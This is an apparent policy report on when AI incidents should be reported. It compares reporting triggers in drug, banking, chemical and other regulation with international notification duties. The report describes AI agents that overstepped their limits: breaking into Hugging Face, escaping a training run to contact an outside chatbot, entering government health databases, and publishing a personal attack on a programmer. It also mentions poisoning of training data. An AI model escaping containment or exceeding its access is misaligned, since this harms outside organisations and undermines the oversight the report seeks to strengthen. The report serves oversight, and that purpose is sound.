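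If the numbers are right, at most about a third of the incidents were public. An agent briefly reaching a forbidden website and the break-in at Hugging Face may each count as one loss of control, so the numbers don't show that OpenAI carried out 80 attacks. They also don't show that OpenAI broke a reporting law more than 50 times. A company has no general duty to announce every loss of control to the public, and SB 53 doesn't require it to report every one to the state.

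The legal claims fit this reading. Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. Lecher does not mention a missed SB 53 report. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total $400,000. That is less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single missed report, though the court order could cost the company much more.

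Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and issued a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and did not answer detailed questions about the 80 incidents. A company that had reported each incident when it happened would have found it harder to withhold the details later.

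OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The two sides' accounts of OpenAI's openness could also both be partly true, because the company could have published a great deal about Hugging Face while saying little about the rest.

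The complaint also cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Separately, Bonta's office says experimental agents got into government databases containing sensitive health information. Neither IBTimes UK nor The Vanguard USA dates these incidents, so readers can't tell from their reports how long the governments waited for a warning.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have been too slow to stop the episode, but officials could have learned from a report that the new safeguards had failed to contain an agent.

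The figure of 80 also gives a rough idea of how many reports a control-based trigger would produce. If California had required a report of every loss of control regardless of injury, OpenAI would have sent it more than 80 reports. At half an hour each, officials could have read them all in about a week. Near misses would add to the total, perhaps greatly, as would reports from other developers. But the figure gives no reason to expect that such a trigger would overwhelm an authority at once, at least while it covers only a few companies.

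In another lawsuit, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the attacker in a mass shooting at a school, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). None of the triggers above covers a failure to report a dangerous user, and the frontier AI laws deal mainly with dangerous models.

### How many reports the authorities have received

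The incidents include only those that became public. Judging whether authorities receive too many reports requires knowing how many they received and how many were useful. Those counts are not readily available for California, the EU AI Office or the US federal government.

California should be the first to publish information about incidents, because its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) owes the legislature an annual report on critical safety incidents, beginning on 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the state's list of such reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. Until the first report is published, outsiders have little information, because developers submit their reports through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state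 assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

In Europe, two notices are publicly known, both from OpenAI. The Next Web calls the one about the wiki the first serious incident report since the Commission gained its power to fine. If so, the notice about Hugging Face either came before August or was not a formal report. Two notices are a small workload for an office that was adding 38 people at the end of July, but the Commission may well have received others, since it confirmed the wiki report only after the episode had become news.

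Developers' under-reporting in 2026 became known because victims, researchers, journalists and the developers themselves later revealed what had happened. The known cases are a minimum. They over-represent agents that left traces outsiders could find on other people's systems, compared with agents that misbehaved entirely inside a developer's network.

Over-reporting leaves no such traces. A pointless report sits in a confidential file, and neither the company that sent it nor the official who read it has much reason to mention it. California's annual report may not reveal over-reporting either, because the law requires it to cover critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. If staff receive 200 reports and decide that 195 don't describe critical safety incidents, the legislature could learn of only the other five.

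## What vague and precise triggers produced in other fields

Outsiders can't yet tell how many AI incident reports authorities receive, but regulators of drugs, banks, chemicals and mergers have published such figures for decades. In a few cases, someone has also checked whether the reports were worth having.

### Drug trials

The best measurement comes from tests of new drugs in people. In the United States, the company running such a trial (the sponsor) must quickly tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious, unexpected reactions. The duty used to cover events "associated with the use of the drug". The 2001 text of the regulation, *IND safety reports* (IND is "investigational new drug"), defined this as a "reasonable possibility" that the drug had caused the event.

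A sponsor often can't judge from one case whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that its drug caused an adverse event. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer has a heart attack during a trial. The new drug might have caused it, but so might the cancer, an earlier treatment or the patient's age. A sponsor that takes "reasonable possibility" literally can rarely rule the drug out, so it reports the event.

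In 2010 FDA tightened the definition. The current regulation, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires evidence that suggests a causal relationship, and gives three examples:

- a single case of something rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as liver injury
- one or more cases of something that drugs don't usually cause but that is rare among the people in the trial, such as a torn tendon
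- a comparison showing that a common event happens more often in patients who take the drug than in a control group

The heart attack has to be assessed by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who don't. Suppose there are 12 heart attacks among 500 patients taking the drug and 5 among 500 patients not taking it. If the drug had no effect, a split at least this unfavourable to it would occur about 7 per cent of the time. With twice as many patients and the same rates, the figure would be about 1 per cent. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, so the sponsor decides how uneven the split must be to count as evidence.

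*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), a later study by FDA staff, found that sponsors sent FDA's cancer and blood-disease office an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. The number of reports per drug application rose slightly after the new rule, although FDA had written the rule partly to reduce it. FDA staff then audited 160 randomly selected reports from 2015 and judged only 22, or 14 per cent, informative. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 9 to 20 per cent.

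Vague wording explains only part of this, because sponsors also sent many reports that the clear parts of the rule excluded. In the audit, 54 per cent of the reports described reactions that the sponsor's own documents already listed as expected (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). A sponsor can check such a list without judging what caused the event. Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three legal criteria (serious, unexpected and suspected to be caused by the drug), and 16 of those 38 concerned anticipated events, which patients with the condition being treated often suffer even without the drug.

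The reviewers blamed the risk of liability, differences between countries' rules and unclear thresholds for comparing groups of patients. *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* (Thompson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study, based on two surveys and 20 interviews, in which the rule had reduced the work little or not at all, mainly because sponsors feared the consequences of misjudging causation. Under the regulation, a report isn't an admission that the drug caused anything, but a sponsor that wrongly decides not to report has no similar protection.

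Liability therefore seems to push drug sponsors towards reporting, whereas Hoefer expects it to make AI developers less candid. The difference probably arises because a sponsor that reports a heart attack discloses something the patient's doctor already knows, while an AI developer that reports a loss of control may be giving a plaintiff the first evidence that it happened.

Thompson and colleagues held four focus groups with 23 staff of British academic trials units. Participants felt caught between sensible, proportionate reporting and the fear that someone would later judge their decision inadequate. The volunteers were few, and the first two groups came from a single institution, so the study is better evidence of why staff hesitate than of how often they do. Thompson and colleagues also cite Irish research which found that poor knowledge of the rules and a lack of practical guidance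 led to significant under-reporting of drug reactions.

The FDA has spent years trying to explain its rule. It issued guidance in 2012, a draft on comparing groups in 2015 and a new draft in 2021, and did not complete the current version until December 2025 (FDA, 2025). That version changes the recommended comparisons so that sponsors less often have to find out which patients are taking the drug, knowledge that could bias the trial. Britain has reduced the work each report creates. Since April 2026, sponsors there have sent reports of unexpected reactions only to the medicines regulator, rather than to an ethics committee as well.

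An AI developer has much the same difficulty determining the cause when a supplier's payment system fails after an agent changes a setting. But FDA has an advantage that most AI authorities lack. Sponsors must apply to it before they test a new drug in people, so it knows which trials should be producing reports.

The FDA's rule also handles repeated events better than OpenAI's reasoning about the German wiki did. OpenAI did not report that episode, partly because it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. A drug sponsor need not report single cases of a reaction it has already listed, but it must report any clinically important increase in how often a serious one occurs.

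### Banks and suspicious transactions

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves a crime. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, paraphrases this as transactions that "might be indicative" of money laundering, tax evasion or other crimes. The bank sees the payment but rarely the crime behind it. For example, a customer who deposits $9,500 in cash on three consecutive days may be hiding drug money or depositing the takings of a busy restaurant.

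Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 total is about 13,000 a day, far more than anyone could investigate. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, also imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025 under the law that requires them.

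The number of useless reports is much harder to estimate. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports helped them, so FinCEN can't tell banks which kinds to send more or less of. Nobody has produced an official figure equivalent to the drug reviewers' 14 per cent.

The available figures can support either side. About 12 per cent of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority, the IRS, opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report filed under the same law, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. But FinCEN lists only about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year about people under investigation in five FBI programmes, roughly 0.4 per cent of the total. That share understates the reports' use, because other agencies read them too and a report can become important years later. About nine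 in ten users who answered FinCEN's survey found the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that few people responded.

Unlike an emergency office, police use the reports as an archive. They ran more than 63 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. In 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for an award, investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 440 per case. Most of those reports probably meant little when they arrived. The "crying wolf" problem that Takáts describes is therefore less severe when officials already have a suspect to search for than when they have to find suspects by sifting through the reports. An authority that has to warn suppliers about a rogue agent the same day would have to do that sifting.

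Reporting is also expensive for the banks. At 11 banks examined in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), it accounted for an average of 28 per cent of the cost of complying with the law. But GAO found that more than 72 per cent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used the reports.

Regulators have recently tried to make it safer for banks not to file reports. Many banks used to file one whenever a customer's cash deposits looked as if they might have been split to avoid a reporting limit. FinCEN has since confirmed that banks needn't do so without evidence that the customer meant to evade the limit, PYMNTS reports. Banks also don't have to document every decision not to file. A bank that must write a memo explaining why it didn't file may find it easier to send the report.

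In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators would generally reserve significant action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. The proposal would change the programme rules but not the wording of the reporting trigger, so "suspicious" would remain as vague as before. If the reform works, banks will still file fewer defensive reports, because they will have less to fear from an honest mistake.

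### Personal data and cyber incidents

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If a clerk emails a payroll list to the wrong customer and the customer promises to delete it, the employer has three days to decide whether that promise makes a risk unlikely.

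Early evidence suggests that many organizations were overcautious. Four months after the GDPR took effect in 2018, Britain's data-protection regulator said its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. Around a third of the callers decided, after talking to its staff, that they didn't need to report. Their calls were enquiries rather than completed reports, so no one had to process an unnecessary report. Notifications remained high across Europe, where the law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 a day in the year to January 2025.

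In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed requiring organizations to notify authorities of a breach only when it is likely to cause a "high risk", and giving them 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The GDPR already uses "high risk" to decide when an organization must tell the people affected, so organizations could apply one test to both duties. But authorities currently receive reports of breaches that organizations consider moderate, and can tell an organization when it has underestimated one. Under the proposal they would lose most of those reports and much of their ability to check how organizations classify breaches.

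Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required publicly traded American companies to disclose a "material" cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company whose network has just failed may not know for weeks how many customers it will lose.

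Several early filers disclosed incidents under the SEC's new rule while stating that they had found no material effect or hadn't yet decided whether there was one. Microsoft did this in January 2024, after hackers read its executives' emails. Investors could no longer assume that a filing under the rule meant an incident was material. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to use a separate item on the form for voluntary or undecided disclosures. The trigger stayed the same, but readers could now tell which companies had concluded that an incident was material and which were reporting as a precaution.

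Like AI reporting, both duties require companies to report quickly, with incomplete facts, but outsiders can more easily discover the incidents these duties cover. Criminals often publish stolen data or demand a ransom, and customers notice when a service fails, so a company that doesn't report has reason to expect exposure.

### Chemical studies that stayed in the files

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a chemical company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a substance presents a "substantial risk" to health or the environment. The information is often an animal study that the company commissioned. If rats develop liver tumours at a dose a thousand times higher than workers receive, the company can dispute in good faith whether the risk to people is substantial.

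In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their files and handed over studies they should have reported earlier. They would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. The ordinary penalty was as much as $25,000 a day, or up to about $9 million for a single study that was a year late. Companies sent in more than 10,000 studies.

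This is strong evidence of under-reporting, but the number overstates how much important information had been missing. A company reached the $1 million limit after about 167 animal studies and could submit more at no extra cost, so its lawyers had good reason to send anything that might conceivably qualify. The offer therefore probably caused some over-reporting. Companies also complained that EPA had never made clear which animal results counted, so not every late study had been deliberately hidden.

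Some information stayed unreported despite the bargain. The chemical company DuPont found in 1981 that a substance used to make Teflon could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. EPA learned of this about twenty years later from a lawyer who was suing the company on behalf of people living near its plant. In 2005, DuPont agreed to a settlement of more than $16 million over this and other unreported information.

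Of all these fields, chemical testing is the most similar to the tests an AI developer runs on a model only its own staff use. The company commissions the test, owns the result and has to decide whether a finding in artificial conditions implies a danger outside them. A report could also lead to restrictions on a product that already earns money. But a chemical stays the same, so a study that surfaces ten years late can still protect people, while a report about an AI model retired years ago would mainly be useful as history.

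### Medical devices

A maker of medical devices must report to the FDA within 30 days of receiving information that "reasonably suggests" its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. This wording is about as loose as the wording for drug trials, but a device maker may never hear about the problem. When an insulin pump delivers too much insulin, for example, the nurse may suspect a wrong setting, and the patient may throw the pump away.

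Congress's auditors found in 1986 that hospitals reported less than 1 per cent of their device problems to FDA. Hospitals had no legal duty to report then, but in 1990 Congress required them to report deaths and serious injuries. Everhart and colleagues (2025), in the *BMJ*, examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71 per cent arrived within the 30-day limit, and about 9 per cent arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates. The study covers only submitted reports, so it doesn't measure how many events went unreported.

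This field has both too many reports and gaps in what is reported. FDA received 4.4 million reports over four years, or thousands a day, yet some injuries never reach it, probably because people other than the manufacturer hold much of the information. Congress responded by giving hospitals their own duty to report. California's and New York's AI laws place the duty only on the model's developer, so they have the same weakness that Congress tried to fix.

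### Two precise thresholds

A precise trigger can produce more unnecessary reports than a vague one if its threshold is in the wrong place. American financial firms must report every cash transaction above $10,000 in a day. They filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports, which depend on judgement. GAO counted roughly 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023 and found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal.

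The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, firms would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer reports every year since 2014. Compute thresholds could become outdated in a similar way, and much faster, as more models pass 10^26 operations.

Raising the $10,000 threshold for cash reports would take away some evidence that investigators now use. According to the IRS, the cash reports its criminal investigators used had median amounts of about $12,000 to $12,500, so a threshold of $13,000 would have removed more than half of them. This doesn't show that small transactions are especially suspicious, because most cash reports of any kind are for amounts not far above $10,000. Banks' vaguer duty to report suspicious transactions would still cover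 some of those below the new threshold.

Numerical thresholds can also be unclear. Bank customers learned to split large deposits to stay below the reporting threshold, so in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up related transactions. Some firms told GAO that this requirement was unclear, and some agencies said that large totals combining transactions by unrelated people were of no use to them. Rules for counting training compute could have the same problem once developers start dividing work between models.

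Merger law provides a contrasting case. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the US competition authorities and wait before completing it. Whether they must notify depends mainly on the value of the deal, which they normally know. In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the size threshold to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempted deals with larger deals that still required notice.

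Notifications fell by about 70 per cent. The authorities kept the power to investigate exempt mergers, but their investigations of the newly exempt ones fell almost to zero, while investigations of larger deals did not fall similarly. Mergers between competitors also became more common among the newly exempt deals. Companies seem to have noticed that the authorities were no longer looking and gone ahead with deals they would previously have avoided. The comparison with larger deals makes it unlikely that a general change in the economy explains the result.

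The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to which ones an authority can do without. Most of the notices that stopped in 2001 described harmless mergers, and each would have looked like over-reporting to the official who read it. Together, though, the notices had allowed authorities to find harmful mergers and had discouraged companies from attempting some of them. Without reports, officials would find it easier to track AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations than small mergers, because there are only dozens of these models and most releases are public. But if models that developers use internally were exempt, the authority could know as little about them as merger authorities knew about small mergers.

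### Why some fields get too many reports and others too few

The table compares the five fields where the trigger calls for judgement.

| Field | Who decides whether the trigger applies | Could outsiders discover a missing report? | What reporting can cost beyond paperwork | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Sponsor | Often, because doctors at the trial see the patients | Usually little for a single event | Mostly uninformative reports |
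| Suspicious transactions | Bank | Often, because examiners can review the accounts | Usually little, since the suspect is a customer | Millions of reports, useful share unknown |
| Data and cyber incidents | The organization that suffered the breach | Often, if data appears online or a service fails | An inquiry, lost customers | Many cautious early reports |
| Chemical studies | Manufacturer | Rarely, because the study is in its files | Restrictions and lawsuits over a product on sale | Thousands of late studies |
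| Medical devices | Manufacturer or hospital | Rarely, if the device is gone and staff blamed something else | A recall, lawsuits | Late and missing reports, despite a large volume |

Why some fields get too many reports and others too few is better explained by the chance that somebody else will discover a missing report, together with the possible consequences of reporting. A bank that reports a customer accuses somebody else, whereas a chemical company that reports a study provides evidence against its own product. Who makes the first judgement about causation or risk can't explain the difference, because the reporter does so in every field. The size of the maximum penalty can't explain it either. Chemical companies faced up to $25,000 a day and still kept thousands of studies to themselves, while banks, which can also face very large penalties, file millions of reports.

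This fits the economic models of reporting, but the five cases differ in many other ways, and no government has changed only the chance of detection. The kind of evidence also varies. Drug reviewers read a sample of reports, whereas the figures for banks and data breaches are mostly counts, and a high count doesn't prove that the reports are useless.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to file reports than any of these fields. About 335,000 financial firms and other filers send reports to FinCEN. Even there, the ten largest filers produced about 45 per cent of the year's suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. An AI authority with a dozen companies to supervise could discuss doubtful cases with each of them by phone, as Britain's data-protection staff did with anyone who called. It could also notice if one laboratory sent forty reports a year and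 a similar one sent none. With so few companies, however, the authority could miss a large part of what it needs to know if even one failed to report.

The speed of AI development makes some of these remedies harder to copy. The FDA took fifteen years to go from its new rule to its latest guidance, and a drug's basic chemistry stayed the same during that time. A sponsor can keep a list of expected reactions because everyone in the trial takes the same substance. An agent's developer may change the model, its tools and its permissions several times a year, so a list of expected failures would soon be out of date.

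Rare and very large harms are a further difficulty because nobody can compare rates for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Sponsors and banks have more to work with, since a sponsor can compare heart attacks in two groups of 500 patients and banks have seen millions of suspicious payments. The chemical rule is the closest match for such harms because it requires companies to report signs of danger before anyone has counted victims, but it is also the rule under which companies withheld the most.

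AI incidents fall into both groups. If an agent breaks into another company's system, its developer can expect others to find out and has good reason to report even a doubtful case. If an agent misbehaves only on the developer's own servers, the evidence stays in the developer's logs, as a rat study can stay in a company's files. A single vague reporting duty could therefore bring an authority many reports of incidents it would have heard about anyway, and very few of incidents that only the developer can see.

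## Notifying other countries of effects that may cross borders

Incidents that only the developer can see are even harder to uncover when the people at risk live in another country. Suppose a Californian company's invoice agent starts overwriting bank details at suppliers in Brazil. The Brazilian government can't search the company's logs, so it relies on the company to tell an American authority and on that authority to tell Brazil. If companies report 60 per cent of such incidents and the authority passes on half of those reports, the Brazilian government learns of 30 per cent.

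The government that knows about the danger may also prefer not to warn others. Suppose a warning would save Brazil $500 million and the United States $10 million, but cost American companies $50 million in lost exports. The two countries together would gain $460 million, but the United States would lose $40 million. It might still send the warning in the hope of receiving one later. If a future warning from Brazil would be worth $500 million to the United States, the United States would gain on average by warning Brazil now, as long as this raised the chance of receiving that future warning by more than 8 percentage points. Governments have tried to secure such exchanges of warnings for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and international lawyers have drafted a more general duty to warn other countries about dangerous activities.

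### Radiation that may reach a neighbour

The Soviet government did not warn other countries when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. It announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the *1986 Convention On Early Notification Of A Nuclear Accident* that September. It took effect a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

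A country must give notice of an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". None of these conditions requires proof of harm. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that the duty doesn't depend on how severe the accident is at home. A leak that hurt nobody nearby might be reportable if the wind carried it abroad, but an explosion that killed ten workers and released no radioactive material would not be. Governments use a separate seven-level scale to tell the public how severe an accident is.

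The country where an accident happens is the first to judge whether its effects "could be" significant elsewhere. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. France's radiation-safety institute placed the probable source between the Volga and the Urals, but no country admitted to an accident, and Russia denied that its Mayak reprocessing plant was responsible. The concentrations in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government that knew of a leak could have argued that it had no safety significance abroad. Other countries may be unable to take such a dispute to court. China, for example, has refused to be bound by the treaty's two procedures for settling disputes, according to the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency that receives the notices.

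Europe's detectors showed that there had been a leak, and weather records indicated the region it came from. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company also leaves traces, but they may not show who built the agent. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of recent AI incidents can't be attributed to a known developer.

### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require countries to detect, assess and report possible health emergencies, as Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, explain. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of every event that "may constitute" an emergency of international concern, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. Annex 2 of the Regulations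 turns that phrase into four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* sets out:

- Is the event's effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on international trade or travel?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. Countries must report some diseases regardless of the answers, including even a single case of smallpox. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* gives the deadlines as 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* expressly includes events of unknown cause, so officials can't ignore an event just because they don't know what caused it. If they have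 too little information to answer the questions, they can consult WHO in confidence without formally notifying it, as *IHR brief 2* explains.

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, a 2011 study by Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues in WHO's Bulletin, tested how consistently officials answer the questions. In 2009 the researchers invited the responsible offices in 193 countries to assess a set of invented events, and compared their answers with those of an expert panel. Officials would have reported 80 per cent of the reportable events (sensitivity) and left 50 per cent of the other events unreported (specificity).

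If those rates applied equally to every event, two randomly chosen officials would agree about a reportable event 68 per cent of the time and about any other event 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The study nevertheless reported high reliability overall. According to *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), the two rates come from only five reportable events and four others.

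Edelstein and colleagues ran a larger test with 175 real events, such as the appearance of a new virus or of bacteria that resist a drug. One investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events the experts judged to be of concern, and 80 of the other 129. Just over a third of the reports would have concerned something important, a larger share than FDA staff found among urgent drug reports.

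The investigator's answers matched the experts' 50 per cent of the time on seriousness, 81 per cent on international spread and 96 per cent on trade and travel restrictions. It may therefore be easier to judge whether an effect will cross a border than how serious it will be. But if few of the events led to restrictions, an investigator who always answered no about restrictions would also have scored well on that question.

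Applying the four questions strictly produces too many reports, but governments have applied them much less strictly. Edelstein and colleagues cite a review that found little evidence of countries using Annex 2 "frequently or routinely", and note that political and economic considerations often influence reporting. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of the first known cluster of COVID-19 cases from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and other public reports. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January.

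Two years later, South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the virus, later named Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The fourth question in Annex 2 therefore asks officials to predict restrictions that their own notice may cause. If they answer yes, they are more likely to be required to notify, but they also have more reason to avoid it.

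WHO can still learn of a risk when the government responsible for reporting it does not, because countries must also, as far as practicable, report risks they identify abroad. For example, a hospital that treats an infected traveller can give its own government the evidence. Under a similar rule for AI, Brazil could report the damage its suppliers had suffered without waiting for the United States to do so. This would warn other countries, but only after Brazilian companies had been harmed and somebody had recognised an AI agent as the cause.

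### A low probability of disaster

The nuclear duty begins with an accident, and the health duty with an outbreak. The International Law Commission, whose members the UN General Assembly elects, drafted a duty that begins earlier. Its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm apply to lawful activities that create a risk of significant harm in another country "through their physical consequences". Under the articles, risk includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm.

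In the earlier comparison of legal wordings, the invoice agent had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $5 billion disaster and was almost certain to cause $20 million in small losses. None of the AI laws clearly covered both. The definition in the Commission's articles could cover both if the suppliers were abroad, because the disaster could qualify as improbable but disastrous harm and the small losses as probable and significant harm. Under the Commission's commentary, "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The commentary gives no figure for a low probability or for a disaster, so a government would still have to decide whether 0.1 per cent was too low to count.

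The requirement of physical consequences is a bigger obstacle for AI. The Commission used it to exclude matters such as the effect of one country's monetary policy on another. An AI agent that opened a dam's gates would meet the requirement, but one that changed bank details might not.

Before a country authorises a covered activity, it must assess the risk. If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm abroad, the country must notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding. The notified countries can't veto the activity. The authorising country may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which could include most of what another government would want to know about an unreleased AI model. A country that suspects a danger can ask for notice, but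 it must document its reasons.

The articles have never become a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has enforced similar duties. In 2010 it held that Uruguay had breached a river treaty by authorising pulp mills without first notifying Argentina of the plans, as the treaty required. The court did not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill that was already operating.

In 2015, the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the risk to Nicaragua before building a road beside the San Juan River. The Court declined to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua, because that question would have arisen only after an assessment. A government can thus avoid a ruling on its failure to notify by not assessing the risk, much as a developer can avoid discovering a reportable incident by not looking for one. Unlike a developer under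 California's law, however, the government breaches a separate duty by not assessing the risk.

### A proposed test for AI incidents

No treaty sets out when a government must tell others about an AI incident. In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues proposed criteria for deciding this. They reduced 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and older reporting systems to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order on a flowchart. The Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce developed the proposal with The Future Society, a think tank.

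| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | Discard if not; if the evidence is weak, continue while investigating |
| 2. Scope | Is the system in an excluded field, such as defence? | Continue, because the framework excludes no field |
| 3. Immediate danger | Has AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, have a dangerous model's weights escaped, or has the developer lost the confirmed ability to stop a system? | Escalate if any answer is yes |
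| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Severity | Has any recognised type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate if so |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that calls for action abroad? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7. Permanence | Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate if so |
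| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm that could recur in other developers' systems or other countries? | Alert if so; otherwise discard |

Escalating an incident means mobilising an international response, while issuing an alert means sharing information or offering help. A discarded incident needs no international action, though the developer or its government may still have to deal with it.

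The third criterion works like a list of diseases that must always be reported. Gomez and colleagues argue that escalation shouldn't wait for harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) gives the theft of model weights as an example, whereas California's law requires such a theft to be reported only once somebody has been hurt.

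For the fourth criterion, the assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model. The period is about 60 days for a shared pattern of use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models, which takes longer to notice. Many small harms could then be counted together, which California's single-incident rule doesn't allow.

### How the test handled ten incidents

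Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, then changed some of the facts to see whether the results would change. Five incidents led to escalation:

- hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries
- users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour
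- chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of deaths and hospital admissions
- Russian military intelligence funded a disinformation campaign that used generative AI
- a network linked to the same agency planted false stories online for AI models to absorb in training

Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million login tokens. In the other, an AI agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

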